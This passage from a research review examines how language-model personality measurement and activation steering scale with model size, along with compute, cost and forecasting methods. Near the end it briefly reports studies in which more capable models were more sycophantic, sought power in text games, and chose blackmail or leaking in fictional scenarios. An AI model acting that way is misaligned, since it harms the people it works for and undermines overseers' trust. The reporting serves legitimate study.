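At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Steering relies on the idea that a trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version called persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced the same year.

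The researcher finds the trait's direction, *v*, in the same way that Chaudhary and colleagues looked for signs of test recognition. At a chosen layer, the average activations for text without the trait are subtracted from those for text with it. While the model generates new text, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to its activations, *h*:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

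If a layer had only two activations, averaging (2, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, the direction would be (1, 4). A strength α of 0.5 would add 0.5 to the first activation and 2 to the second. A negative α suppresses the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far a model's activations lie along the direction, without changing them.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, applied this method to the Big Five in 14 instruction-tuned models from 1B to 32B. For each trait, they used 500 first-person statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. They placed each statement in the model's reply to "Tell me about yourself" and recorded the activations. At every layer, they raised the steering strength step by step until the model's text became less fluent, and kept the setting with the strongest effect. To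 compare this with an established prompting method, they had the models answer open-ended questions about everyday situations, and GPT-5.1 rated the trait in each answer from 1 to 5.

Their overall score runs up to 10, but a method that made no difference would score 6. Subtracting 6 gives the average distance between the lowest and highest settings, which again has a maximum of 4. These distances come from written answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the questionnaire distances.

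| Family | Activation steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 2.5 (1B), 2.6 (3B), 3.1 (8B) | 1.5 (1B), 2.3 (3B), 2.7 (8B) |
| Qwen3 | 3.2 (1.7B), 3.0 (4B), 3.3 (8B), 3.1 (14B), 3.2 (32B) | 2.1 (1.7B), 2.6 (4B), 2.5 (8B), 2.6 (14B), 2.7 (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 1.9 (4B), 2.7 (12B), 1.5 (27B) | 2.7 (4B), 2.3 (12B), 3.0 (27B) |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 1.8 (7B), 2.5 (32B) | 1.1 (7B), 1.3 (32B) |

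In all four families, prompting had a stronger effect in the largest model than in the smallest, which agrees with the results from the older PaLM and Llama 2 models. Activation steering became more effective with size in Llama and Olmo but hardly changed in Qwen3. In Gemma 3, it failed almost completely in the 1B model, which Blas and colleagues left out of their later analyses. Among the other Gemma 3 models, it was weakest in the 27B model.

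To save memory, the researchers compressed the models above 12B to 4 bits per parameter. This might have weakened steering in Gemma 3 27B, but steering worked well in Qwen3 32B, which they also compressed.

Activation steering beat prompting in 11 of the 14 models, with reported gains of 3.6 to 16.4 per cent. These percentages understate the difference because the score starts from 6, not 0. In the 32B Olmo model, which had the 16.4 per cent gain, steering raised the score 2.5 points above that starting point and prompting raised it 1.3. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone in 13 of the 14 models.

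Steering one trait also shifted the others. In Qwen3, the average strength of the correlation between the steered trait and the other four was 0.7 at 1.7B, 0.4 at 8B and 0.6 at 32B, so this side effect neither grew nor shrank steadily with size. The correlation measures how consistently the other traits moved with the steered one, not how far they moved. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in 10 models, as they tend to in people. Neuroticism and conscientiousness, which tend to move in opposite directions in people, did so in only one model.

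### Does steering get weaker as models grow?

Researchers who steered concepts other than personality also disagree about the effect of size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 23 concepts in five Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B. Steering worked for five concepts in the smallest model and nine in the largest, with no further gain above 2.8B.

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), the effect became weaker with size. The experiment steered the three Llama 2 models towards or away from refusing requests, and a fitted curve summarises the peak effect *y* at a size of *x* billion parameters:

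$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. One suggested explanation is that larger models do more computation after the researcher adds the vector, which weakens the vector's effect. But the curve has three adjustable numbers and describes three models, so it could fit almost any decline that levels off. It also predicts 0.08 for a 700B model, which assumes that nothing changes after 70B.

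*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared 7B and 32B OLMo models on 16 combinations of dataset and steering method. The smaller model did significantly better on eight and the larger on two, with no clear difference on the other six. Blas and colleagues found the opposite for the Big Five in their Olmo models. The two studies may disagree because they scored steering differently. The first scored the text's coherence and variety as well as the success of the steering, whereas Blas and colleagues looked for the strongest effect a model could produce while remaining fluent. A larger model could respond more strongly to steering and still lose more variety in its writing.

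### Transferring a method and transferring a result

A researcher can give the same shaping prompt to an 8B and a 540B model, but can't reuse a persona vector from one in the other. Each model has its own activations, and larger models usually have more of them at each layer. The researcher can use the same procedure to find a vector, but has to repeat and tune it on every model. The settings differ even among models of similar size. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), whose tests include the Big Five, steers Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 but Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B at layer 21, and tunes the other settings for each concept.

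Finding a direction for a trait also doesn't guarantee that it will steer the model well. Frising and Balcells looked for Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025). They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find the directions in its activations that best predicted the characters' scores. The directions clearly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, including words that weren't in the questionnaire.

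When the researchers asked the model to choose five of ten statements that described it, steering moved its choices from introverted to extraverted. Adding a character description to the prompt removed this effect completely. The researchers read the model's open-ended answers instead of scoring them, and saw little difference from steering. Strong steering turned the text into gibberish.

This could suggest that larger models resist steering in ordinary writing, since Blas and colleagues found strong effects there in models up to 32B. But the weak result at 70B may instead come from the method. Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the prompt, while Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token the model generated and found that adding it less often weakened the effect. Telling these explanations apart would require running one method on both groups of models.

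*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to three mid-sized models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model played 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and the researchers compared its activations in those roles with those from its normal replies. In every model, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default assistant. The roles' positions on this dimension correlated at over 0.92 between each pair of models. On the second dimension, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and each of the other two.

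Similar directions had different effects in different models. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant direction, Qwen most often claimed to be a person, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. Under strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. When the researchers added the assistant direction to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, both models described themselves in more agreeable terms, but Gemma also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama became less open. Testing only one of these models would have led to wrong predictions about the side effects in the other. The models come from different developers, so the differences can't be attributed to size.

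The best settings varied too. To keep models in their usual role, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. This cut harmful replies to prompts designed to elicit them by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. It worked best across 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

The largest model in any of these activation experiments has 70B parameters. Refitting trait directions has worked in several model families, so it is reasonable to expect that a 400B open-weight model also has usable ones. Researchers would need to measure on that model how strongly these directions change its behaviour and which other traits change with them. Outside researchers can't access the activations of closed models. Prompts work on closed models as well, and the evidence for them extends to 540B parameters, though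 only in Flan-PaLM.

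## What do limited compute and access keep researchers from testing?

Few researchers could have tested Flan-PaLM 540B. Serapio-García's team included Google DeepMind staff and could directly read the probabilities that the PaLM models gave each answer option. Researchers without such access face three limits. A large open-weight model may not fit on their hardware. A closed model runs on its developer's hardware, but every answer costs money. Developers also keep some information about closed models private, no matter how much a customer is willing to pay.

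### Memory for open-weight models

To run a model at a practical speed, researchers normally keep all its parameters in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation. The parameters take up this many gigabytes:

$$M = N \times \frac{b}{8}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions and *b* is the number of bits per parameter. Models commonly use 16 bits, so a 405B model needs 810 GB. Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits.

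| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3 14B | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Qwen3 235B | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

These are minimum figures, because the processors also need memory for the text and for intermediate results.

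Mixture-of-experts models need memory for all their parameters, because different tokens use different ones. Qwen3 235B therefore needs more than three times as much memory as Llama 3.1 70B, although it uses less than a third of the computation per token.

Schwager and colleagues ran their 13 models on one Nvidia L40S, a processor with 48 GB of memory. The largest have 14B parameters and fit at 16 bits, while Qwen3 32B would fit only after compression.

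Tosato and colleagues tested much larger models. They list four Nvidia H100 processors with 80 GB of memory each, 320 GB in total. Llama 3.1 405B fits in that memory at 4 bits per parameter, but not at 8 or 16. The two 671B DeepSeek models they used in the reasoning tests don't fit even at 4 bits. They don't state in the methods section what precision they used for any model, or whether they ran the largest ones on more than four processors.

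The experiments ran on TamIA, a Canadian cluster for AI research. Each of TamIA's GPU servers, called nodes, has four 80 GB H100s, according to documentation from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, so the researchers may have been describing a single node. A copy of the documentation at the University of Alberta says a job can use several nodes. Three would hold the 405B model at 16 bits, and five would hold a 671B model. The copy also lists nodes with eight 141 GB processors, each of which could hold the 405B model uncompressed. PERSIST's largest models may therefore have run either at full precision or compressed, which affects how much its comparison by size can show.

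### Compressing only the largest models

Quantization rounds a model's parameters. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Quantization methods rescale small groups of parameters to keep the rounding errors low, but small errors can still change an answer when two options are nearly tied. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.41 and "5" a probability of 0.40, moving 0.01 from the first to the second changes its answer at temperature 0.

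A researcher who can run 8B and 70B models at 16 bits but has to compress a 405B model to 4 bits can't separate the effect of the largest model's size from that of compression. Suppose the standard deviations of the models' answers are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.38, so stability seems to improve little beyond 70B. If compression raised the largest model's figure by 0.06, the uncompressed model would have had 0.32, and the improvement would have continued. Compression could instead lower variability by pushing answers towards one end of the scale, and the researcher would then wrongly credit the gain in stability to size. Compressing all three models to 4 bits would solve the problem only if compression affected small and large models equally.

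One check comes from the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which compares how well models keep simulated people's values stable across contexts. The team used a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B because its compute was limited. It compared this version with a 16-bit one hosted by Together AI and saw no drastic change in performance, but the hosted version accepted only about 4,000 tokens, so the comparison covers only the problems short enough to fit. Also, a change of 0.06 in a standard deviation would alter the conclusion in the example, but it might not count as drastic.

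In their steering experiments, Blas and colleagues used 4-bit precision only for models above 12B, so either size or precision could explain a difference between those models and the smaller ones. Serapio-García and colleagues quantized all their PaLM models but ran the open-weight ones at full precision, so comparing Flan-PaLM with Llama 2-Chat mixes quantized and unquantized models, while comparing Flan-PaLM 8B with 540B does not. They don't know whether OpenAI had quantized the GPT models they used. Researchers can't choose a closed model's precision, so they can't rule out precision as the reason it differs from another model.

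### What a research cluster provides

Researchers at Canadian institutions can apply to use the TamIA computing cluster, but lead researchers need an allocation from their AI institute. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Service Catalogue* limits each job to 24 hours and requires it to use all four processors on each node it receives. Someone testing an 8B model, which needs 16 GB of memory, therefore has to take a node with 320 GB and will waste most of it unless they run several copies side by side. These rules favour large batches of prompts for small models. Testing a 405B model is difficult because the researcher has to get several nodes at once.

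Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which most of the PERSIST researchers belong, publishes its share of three national clusters for April 2026 to spring 2027. Research groups in its first two tiers share the equivalent of 143 GPUs on TamIA. Groups in the third tier share the equivalent of 75 on Killarney, which has both H100 and L40S GPUs, and 82 on Vulcan, which has only L40S GPUs. Running Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits on three H100 nodes would occupy 12 GPUs, about 8 per cent of the TamIA share. That is feasible for a day or two, but harder to justify for months of repeated tests. Mila specialises in AI, so its figures are a poor guide to what a psychology department elsewhere can use.

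TamIA's compute nodes also have no internet access, so a program running on them can't send questions to a closed model. Researchers who want to compare open-weight and closed models need a second setup for the closed ones, though an ordinary computer is enough.

### The price of closed models

Developers usually charge separately for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and output tokens, which the model generates. Suppose a model costs 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens, and that each questionnaire item takes 150 input tokens and 5 output tokens. The 523,750 answers that Serapio-García and colleagues collected from each model would then cost

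$$523{,}750 \times \frac{150 \times 4 + 5 \times 20}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 367 \text{ dollars}$$

If the model also generated 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the developer charged for them as output, the cost would rise to about 5,600 dollars. Reasoning would make up over 90 per cent of that.

The table applies the same assumptions to other designs. The shaping experiments used longer prompts than this, so their real cost would be higher.

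| Design, for one model | Answers | Cost without reasoning | Cost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, 30 repetitions | 1,320 | 1 dollar | 14 dollars |
| Contreras's 344 items, 30 repetitions | 10,320 | 7 dollars | 110 dollars |
| Validity checks by Serapio-García and colleagues | 523,750 | 370 dollars | 5,600 dollars |
| The same checks and both questionnaire experiments on shaping | 1,678,750 | 1,200 dollars | 18,000 dollars |
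| All prompts used by Schwager and colleagues, 30 repetitions | 6,656,250 | 4,700 dollars | 71,000 dollars |

At these prices, researchers can afford to give a frontier model a personality questionnaire many times. Cost becomes a serious obstacle when they combine many personas with many prompt versions, turn on reasoning and test several models. Doing all of this with ten reasoning models would cost about 710,000 dollars, which is beyond most academic budgets.

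Including the conversation history also raises the price, because the prompts keep getting longer. Suppose every completed question adds 70 tokens to the next prompt. The total input for a questionnaire of *n* items is then

$$150n + 70 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With history included, the BFI's 44 items take 72,820 tokens, 11 times as many as without it. The 300-item IPIP-NEO takes about 3.2 million, 71 times as many as without history, and the input for a single run would cost nearly 13 dollars instead of 18 cents. Short questionnaires are therefore cheaper for testing the effects of history, although longer ones usually give more reliable scores.

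Some published designs are smaller for the models that are harder to run or call. In their reasoning tests, Tosato and colleagues limited the two Claude models to 70 runs each, compared with 250 for the other models, and did not state a reason. Fewer runs make the measured variability less precise. If answers are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a standard deviation σ from *n* runs is

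$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

If the standard deviation is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.013 with 250 runs and 0.026 with 70. Seventy runs are enough to detect a large effect of reasoning in these two models. Testing only two Claude models is a greater weakness, and more runs can't fix it.

Limited compute can exclude small models too. To save compute, Serapio-García and colleagues had only the most capable model in each family write social media posts, a task that required 56,250 texts per model. Testing only the largest model in a family shows what is possible, but it can't show whether the results depend on model size.

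Measuring behaviour adds the cost of human raters, which can exceed the cost of running the model. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras paid 151 people 2.50 dollars per session, about 380 dollars in all before any platform fees. They rated 300 of the 2,500 replies, about three times each. Rating every reply as often would have cost about 3,100 dollars. Under the assumed prices, collecting all 2,500 replies would cost 27 dollars, with 200 input and 500 output tokens each.

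Contreras, an independent researcher, paid for the model queries with personal funds and research credits from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud. Such credits let people without a university budget test closed models. But all four companies had models in the study, so researchers who use these credits partly depend on the developers they evaluate. Contreras declared no conflicts of interest.

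### Probabilities and sampling settings

Researchers can't get option probabilities from a service that doesn't provide them, whatever their budget. Only seven of the 25 models that Contreras tested returned token probabilities. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano did, but GPT-5.4 Mini and all the Claude and Gemini models did not. Some open-weight models, such as Gemma 3 27B on Amazon's platform, also returned none because Contreras used them through cloud platforms. A researcher who downloaded Gemma 3 27B could read its probabilities, but would need about 54 GB of processor memory to run it at 16 bits.

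Lack of access to a model's answer probabilities has little effect on average scores. In the seven models whose probabilities were available, item scores averaged over 30 sampled answers correlated at 0.999 with scores calculated from the probabilities. The lack of access matters more to researchers studying how small changes in a prompt affect the full distribution of answers.

Schwager and colleagues used 3,125 prompts for each of 71 items, or 221,875 prompts per model, and read the answer probabilities once per prompt. Replacing each reading with 30 sampled answers would require about 6.7 million calls per model and give noisier results. If a model gave "4" and "5" equal probability under two different prompts, the true distance between the distributions would be zero, but the distance measured from 30 samples each would average about 0.10. For comparison, Qwen3 14B's answers to equivalent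 prompts differed by 0.58 on average.

Option probabilities also show how often a model would have written something other than a permitted answer. Most of the models that Schwager and colleagues tested gave 10 to 15 per cent of the probability to other tokens. This share was over 30 per cent for the two larger Ministral models and below 2.2 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 14B. Researchers cannot see this difference if they use a service that forces a model to return a valid rating.

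Schwager and colleagues chose open-weight models because they needed transparent, reproducible access to these probability distributions. They conclude that their results can't show whether closed models overcome the sensitivity to prompts. The need for access explains why they left out closed models, but not why they tested nothing larger than 14B parameters, because larger open-weight models also provide that access.

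Developers can also fix the sampling settings. If a researcher can't set the temperature to 0, as Tosato and colleagues did in most tests, random sampling adds its own variation to that caused by the prompts. If the two sources are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2$$

If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 from the prompts and 0.4 from sampling, the total would be 0.5. A researcher who compared this model with one at temperature 0 would overestimate the first model's sensitivity to prompts. Repeating each prompt would show how much variation comes from sampling, but would multiply the number of calls. Reasoning models cause a similar problem even when researchers control the settings because, as Tosato and colleagues note, they perform poorly at temperature 0.

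### Reasoning, base models and changing versions

Tosato and colleagues read the models' reasoning to find out why it made the answers less consistent. If a developer hides the reasoning, researchers can still measure the inconsistency but can't look for its cause this way. A summary of the reasoning may not be enough, because it could leave out the step that changed the answer.

Developers of closed models often don't offer the base version. Serapio-García and colleagues could not measure how later training affected GPT-4o because OpenAI provides no base model for it. The largest base model in their study has 70B parameters, so their finding that instruction tuning matters more than size comes from small and mid-sized models. In a closed frontier model, outsiders can see only the combined effect of size and instruction tuning.

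Researchers may not know even a model's basic design. When developers did not disclose whether a model was a mixture of experts, Contreras inferred it from public reporting. Without the total or active parameter count, researchers can't tell whether a more expensive version has more parameters, uses more of them per token, or differs only in price.

A service may also limit how many requests a customer can send per minute. Collecting 523,750 answers would take more than seven days at 50 requests a minute, but under nine hours at 1,000. Contreras reached such a limit with DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's Azure platform and collected about 80 per cent of the answers from DeepSeek's own service instead. Both services offered the model under the same name, but any difference in how they ran it would add to the variation in its scores.

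Safety filters can also affect the answers. Contreras chose the least restrictive settings available, but filters at xAI and Xiaomi still blocked a few requests, even when they were repeated. A missing answer therefore may not be a refusal by the model itself.

Developers can withdraw closed models before a study is complete. Contreras planned to exclude any model that became unavailable during data collection, although none did. Serapio-García and colleagues recorded the dated versions of the GPT models, but that doesn't help anyone repeat the experiment after the developer withdraws those versions.

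Test results also lag behind new releases. The frontier models in Contreras's study were available in early 2026, and Meyer and colleagues tested their proprietary models in April and May. Mikaelson and colleagues included later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but tested them only on gambles, so those results include no trait scores.

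## How can researchers learn about large models on a small budget?

A researcher with a fixed budget can give a questionnaire many times to a few models or a few times to many. If the aim is to estimate the average trait score of a class of models, the variance of that estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{MR}$$

Here *M* is the number of models and *R* is the number of runs on each. The variance σ²_model comes from real differences between models, and σ²_run comes from differences between repeated runs of one model.

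Suppose the variance between models is 0.04 and the variance between runs of the same model is 0.09. With ten models and 250 runs each, the variance of the average score is 0.04/10 + 0.09/2,500, or about 0.0040. With forty models and 10 runs each, it is 0.04/40 + 0.09/400, or about 0.0012. The second design has less than a third of the variance and uses 400 runs instead of 2,500. Adding more runs per model to the first design would not bring its variance below 0.0040. The formula assumes the models are independent, so using forty models from only ten families would reduce the variance by less.

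Adding a model also takes time to download it, set it up and check its output. If that costs as much as *c* runs, the best number of runs per model is

$$R = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}}$$

With the same variances and a set-up cost equal to 100 runs, this gives 15 runs.

Published designs often use more runs. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras ran every item 30 times, and guardedness scores from the two halves of the runs correlated at 0.975. At that level of noise, five runs would have given a reliability of about 0.93. The same number of calls would have covered 50 models with 15 runs each, and Contreras says a study needs roughly 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and behaviour. The human ratings would have cost more, though. More runs are also worthwhile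 when the study is measuring variability itself, as in PERSIST.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small set of models can be. The researchers compared how well models recognise harmless behaviour in records of other systems' actions with how well the same models avoid carrying out harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 across the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Repeating the tests on the first seven models would have made the false trade-off look more certain.

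Testing more small models can't replace testing large ones. Suppose trait scores vary around a straight line in log size with a standard deviation of 0.2. Forty models spread evenly from 1B to 10B on a log scale would estimate the line's value at 400B with a standard error of 0.23. Ten models spread evenly from 1B to 400B would reduce the standard error to 0.12. The larger sample is less precise because all its models are far from 400B, and its standard error doesn't account for the risk that the trend stops being linear somewhere above 10B.

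### Forecasting the largest model in a family

A size ladder is a set of models from one family, tested at every available size with the same questionnaire, prompts and numerical precision. The models share much of their training. Researchers can test every size except the largest, fit a trend, and publish a forecast for the largest model before testing it, so that the result can prove the forecast wrong.

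Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models can serve as a ladder with sizes of 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B and 405B. Suppose the four smaller ones have agreeableness scores of 3.50, 3.64, 3.80 and 4.08. The best-fitting line rises by 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in size and predicts 4.33 for the 405B model. The 95 per cent prediction interval is

$$\hat{y} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum(x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

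Here *s* is the typical distance of the scores from the line (0.013), *n* is the number of models tested, *x* is log size and *x*₀ is the log size of the largest model. The multiplier *t* is 4.30 because four points leave only two degrees of freedom. The interval runs from 4.23 to 4.42.

The researchers should also write down a simpler rival forecast, for example that the 405B model will score 4.08, the same as the 70B model. If the 405B model scores 4.30, the trend's forecast passes. A score of 4.10 would be a failure, because it lies outside the interval and is closer to the rival forecast. The researchers would then have to conclude that the small models' trend did not hold for this trait in this family.

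A forecast's interval also has to be narrow enough that a plausible score could fall outside it. If the four scores lay about 0.08 points from the line instead of 0.013, the interval would run from 3.73 to 4.92, and almost any plausible score would fall inside it. Researchers can avoid counting such a result as a success by setting a maximum width in advance and treating any wider interval as no forecast.

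The same procedure works for other claims, such as whether personas have more effect or answers are steadier in larger models. For example, a forecast based on the PERSIST models under 50B parameters would have been that conversation history makes larger models' answers less steady, and the results from the four larger models would have contradicted it.

The main difficulty is that model families come in too few sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that open families usually have three to five, which is too few for reliable predictions. The Llama series has five only when two releases are combined, and their training may differ. One correct forecast also counts as only one success, however many items the questionnaire has. Researchers would need to repeat the forecast in several families before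 relying on the method for a model they can't test.

### Shorter and adaptive questionnaires

Researchers can also save calls by asking fewer questions. Item response theory, a set of statistical models of how people answer test items, helps them choose which questions to keep. For a question with a right answer, a common version gives the probability of success as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

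Here θ is the respondent's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability rises with ability. For personality items with five options, a similar model uses a threshold between each pair of neighbouring options instead of a single difficulty.

An item provides the most information about respondents whose θ is close to its *b*. This amount, called the Fisher information, is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). If *a* is 2 and θ is 0, an item with *b* = 0 has a Fisher information of 1, while one with *b* = 2 has only 0.07. It would take about 14 items of the second kind to learn as much as from one of the first.

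An adaptive test uses this to choose each question. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for medical questions. The test starts with a random item. After each answer, it estimates the model's ability from all the answers so far and selects the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate. It stops after a set number of items. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016) reports that Montgomery and Cutler used adaptive testing to measure people's political knowledge more accurately with a questionnaire 40 per cent shorter.

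The savings for language models can be much larger. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated the item parameters of six ability tests from the published results of 102 models. With those parameters fixed, they tested six other models, from 2.8B to 65B, at many points during training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their adaptive method used fifty times fewer items than random selection, yet predicted performance on a related test better and with less noise.

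Keeping the parameters fixed assumes that each item works the same way in the new models as in the old ones. This assumption, called measurement invariance, is what is in question when a personality test is fitted on small models and used on large ones. *Raising the Bar* (2024), which applies adaptive testing to models' values, similarly warns that items difficult for language models may not be difficult for people.

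Response bias makes the problem worse because it explains most of the variation Meyer and colleagues found between models. A single θ fitted to such data would probably represent the tendency to choose high answers, and the adaptive test would then select the items that best measure that bias. Researchers can reduce this risk by modelling the bias separately and requiring equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items in every short form.

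Researchers also need to test some items directly on large models to check for what Ye and colleagues call differential item functioning, where an item works differently in one group than in another. Suppose a large model plays a persona whose answers to the other extraversion items imply θ = 1. If the parameters from small models predict an answer of 3.4 to "Is talkative" and the large model keeps answering 4.2, that item's parameters don't carry over.

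Giving all 300 IPIP-NEO items to a closed model under 50 personas takes 15,000 answers, which cost about $11 at the prices assumed earlier, or about $160 with reasoning. Researchers can therefore afford to check every item on several large models first, then use a short form for studies that test each persona with thousands of prompt versions.

*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such checks are needed. The researchers had models rate themselves on many traits, then checked whether the same traits went together as in people's ratings of fictional characters. For closed models, the correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-5. For open models it was below 0.50, and close to zero for Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Parameters fitted on those open models would be a poor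 basis for scoring the closed ones. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since the 70B model did no better than most of the smaller ones.

An alternative is to set item parameters without fitting them to any population of models. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do this for propensities, their term for tendencies such as risk aversion and extraversion. Too much of a tendency can harm performance as much as too little, so they give each task a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ. The probability of success is

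$$P = A \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_l)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u-\theta)}}$$

The constant *A* makes the probability of success 1 at the middle of the range, and the researchers make the slope *a* steeper for narrow ranges. In one of their examples, a model chooses between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars, which has the highest expected value, and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. They set the limits of the range at −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion. With a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 would always succeed, one at 1 would succeed about 54 per cent of the time, and one at 3 about 4 per cent.

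The researchers used GPT-4.1 with written rubrics to set the limits for each task. They kept the tasks easy so that failures would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability, which is useful when comparing small models with large ones. They prompted models from six families towards one tendency or its opposite, and estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. Combining measures of tendency and ability gave better predictions than using either alone.

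This avoids fitting the scale to small models' habits, but GPT-4.1's limits could still be wrong for a particular model. Researchers can check them by comparing the predicted success rates with a large model's actual rates. The method measures choices in tasks, so it can't establish whether a questionnaire score carries over.

### Using measured ability instead of parameter count

Ladders exclude most frontier models because developers don't publish those models' sizes. Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling, which replaces size with ability as measured by standard tests. Anyone who can query a model can measure its ability, so this method can include closed models.

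They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation and the first three for about 97 per cent. Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same computation.

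To apply this to a trait, a researcher could rescale the score from 1–5 to a proportion, *y* = (score − 1)/4, and fit

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \alpha + \beta S$$

where *S* is measured ability. This curve can't exceed the end of the scale as a straight line can. If the score is 4.20 at *S* = 0 and 4.50 at *S* = 1, the curve predicts 4.70 at 2 and 4.82 at 3.

Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting curves to the results of 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicting the results of 30 models trained with more. The predictions were accurate for several tasks on which performance had seemed to jump suddenly with size, and much better than predictions based on training computation. In May 2024, they also published forecasts for models that did not yet exist. Four months later, these forecasts fit 20 new models well, including Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate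 test with chat models, they predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from the results of weaker models.

Researchers can save money by testing a few well-chosen models. Ruan and colleagues looked for small sets that would keep the expected prediction error low, and found that 12 models reproduced the main trends from all 47. Their recommended set of 12 includes Falcon 180B, but they also list sets with no model above 7B parameters. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) suggests running fewer tests and predicting a model's missing scores from those already available, with disagreement between predictors as a sign that a prediction is unreliable.

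These forecasts all concern abilities. The nearest application to dispositions is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which combined 12 ability tests into one score for 26 chat models and correlated that score with results on safety tests. More capable models scored higher on a test of moral knowledge (a correlation of 0.82). But they were also more sycophantic (−0.67, where higher scores mean safer behaviour) and tended to behave worse in text adventure games that offer chances to seek power or cause harm (−0.50). Moral knowledge can therefore improve while behaviour gets worse as models become more capable, so a trend in questionnaire answers is a weak basis for forecasting behaviour.

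These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers measured correlations but did not predict the results of stronger models. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 21 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to choose blackmail or leaking more often in fictional scenarios (the correlation between knowledge scores and safe behaviour was −0.44).

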